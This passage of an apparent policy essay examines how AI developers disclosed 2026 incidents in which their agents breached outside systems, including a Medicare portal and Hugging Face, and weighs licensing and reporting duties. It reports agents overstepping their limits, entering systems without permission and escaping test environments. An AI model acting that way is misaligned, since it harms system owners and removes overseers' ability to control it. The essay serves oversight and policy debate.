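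State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier, vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because that bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The federal discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act also dropped the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

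### Incidents that emerged later

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay may have mattered more than the breach, because the portal's owner had no reason to check what the agent had seen for about three months.

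By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). But Reuters connected the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

Anthropic searched its own records for problems and, between 30 July and 9 September, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) called the models' conduct reckless and found no attempt at concealment.

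| Incident | Who detected it | How long disclosure took | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | OpenAI confirmed its role five days after the victim's announcement | The agents' conduct over 18 days, and the victim's own timeline |
| Medicare portal | Australia learned of it from others | About three months to reach the government | Australia could examine its own portal, but only from September |
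| OpenAI's 19 cases | OpenAI and third parties | From a few weeks to about five months for most | Mainly the cases and details OpenAI chose to publish |
| Anthropic's four cases | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | The first followed nine days after OpenAI's July announcement | Mainly Anthropic's own assessment |

KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean their models had behaved better. By the end of September, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

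### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State officials have struggled to learn more than the companies have published. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" by citing OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's report (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and kept testing dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed.

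According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If all 19 published cases are among these, the public has heard about fewer than a quarter of them. The rest may be trivial, but outsiders can't tell. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

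These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

### Is voluntary disclosure working?

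A defender of voluntary disclosure can point out that most of this evidence came from the companies. OpenAI published facts that embarrassed it and contributed to a lawsuit. Anthropic searched its old transcripts though no law required it to. Both gave outsiders access, and their example put pressure on competitors. OpenAI also asked California to add rules that went beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026), which a company that only wanted to hide information would be unlikely to do.

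The timing weakens this defence. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the break-in after Hugging Face announced the attack, when investigators might have traced it anyway. Anthropic's search is much better evidence of candour because nobody had accused the company of anything, but the search followed a competitor's scandal. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the two companies might have made neither disclosure that summer.

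A more serious problem is that the public record includes only incidents that a company disclosed or somebody else discovered, so it's impossible to tell from the number of disclosures what share of incidents companies kept to themselves. The figure of 80 is the closest thing to a total for any developer, and it became public through an attorney general's investigation.

The record suggests that voluntary disclosure produced useful accounts of incidents that had already become hard to ignore, but did not reliably warn the people affected or let outsiders judge the company's own conduct. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to verify what they say. So far, California has relied much more on trust than on verification. The paper also says that the state must make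 sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

### What a licence would have changed

Many of these incidents happened in internal tests, some with unreleased models, so a licence that applied only to public releases would have changed very little. A licence would have to cover internal use as well.

Compulsory logging alone wouldn't have changed much either, since both companies already had the records. A deadline for investigating alerts could have made a difference. If OpenAI had had two weeks to explain May's unauthorised traffic to a regulator, it might have found the weakness before July. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers a critical incident, so a developer that is slow to understand an alert also has longer to report the incident.

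The Medicare case shows why a licence should require a developer that discovers its agents have entered a system without permission to warn the system's owner within about three days. SB 53 has no such duty. Even if OpenAI had filed a report in June, the statute's list of permitted recipients includes the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but no foreign government or affected business. An agent operator should have the same duty to warn the owner, and should also tell the developer, because the developer's other customers may have the same problem.

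Guaranteed evaluator access would have let METR examine OpenAI's decisions as well as its agents. The regulator could also have asked for the full list of incidents and checked a sample against the logs, which would have shown whether the unpublished cases were trivial. A shutdown switch would have helped least, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

The list should include near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but harms nobody. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of the countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

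California has sued OpenAI partly over facts the company had admitted. If reporting is compulsory, AI companies' lawyers may therefore advise them to investigate less and write less down. A regulator can reduce this risk by treating a prompt, complete report as a strong reason for leniency and by penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself.
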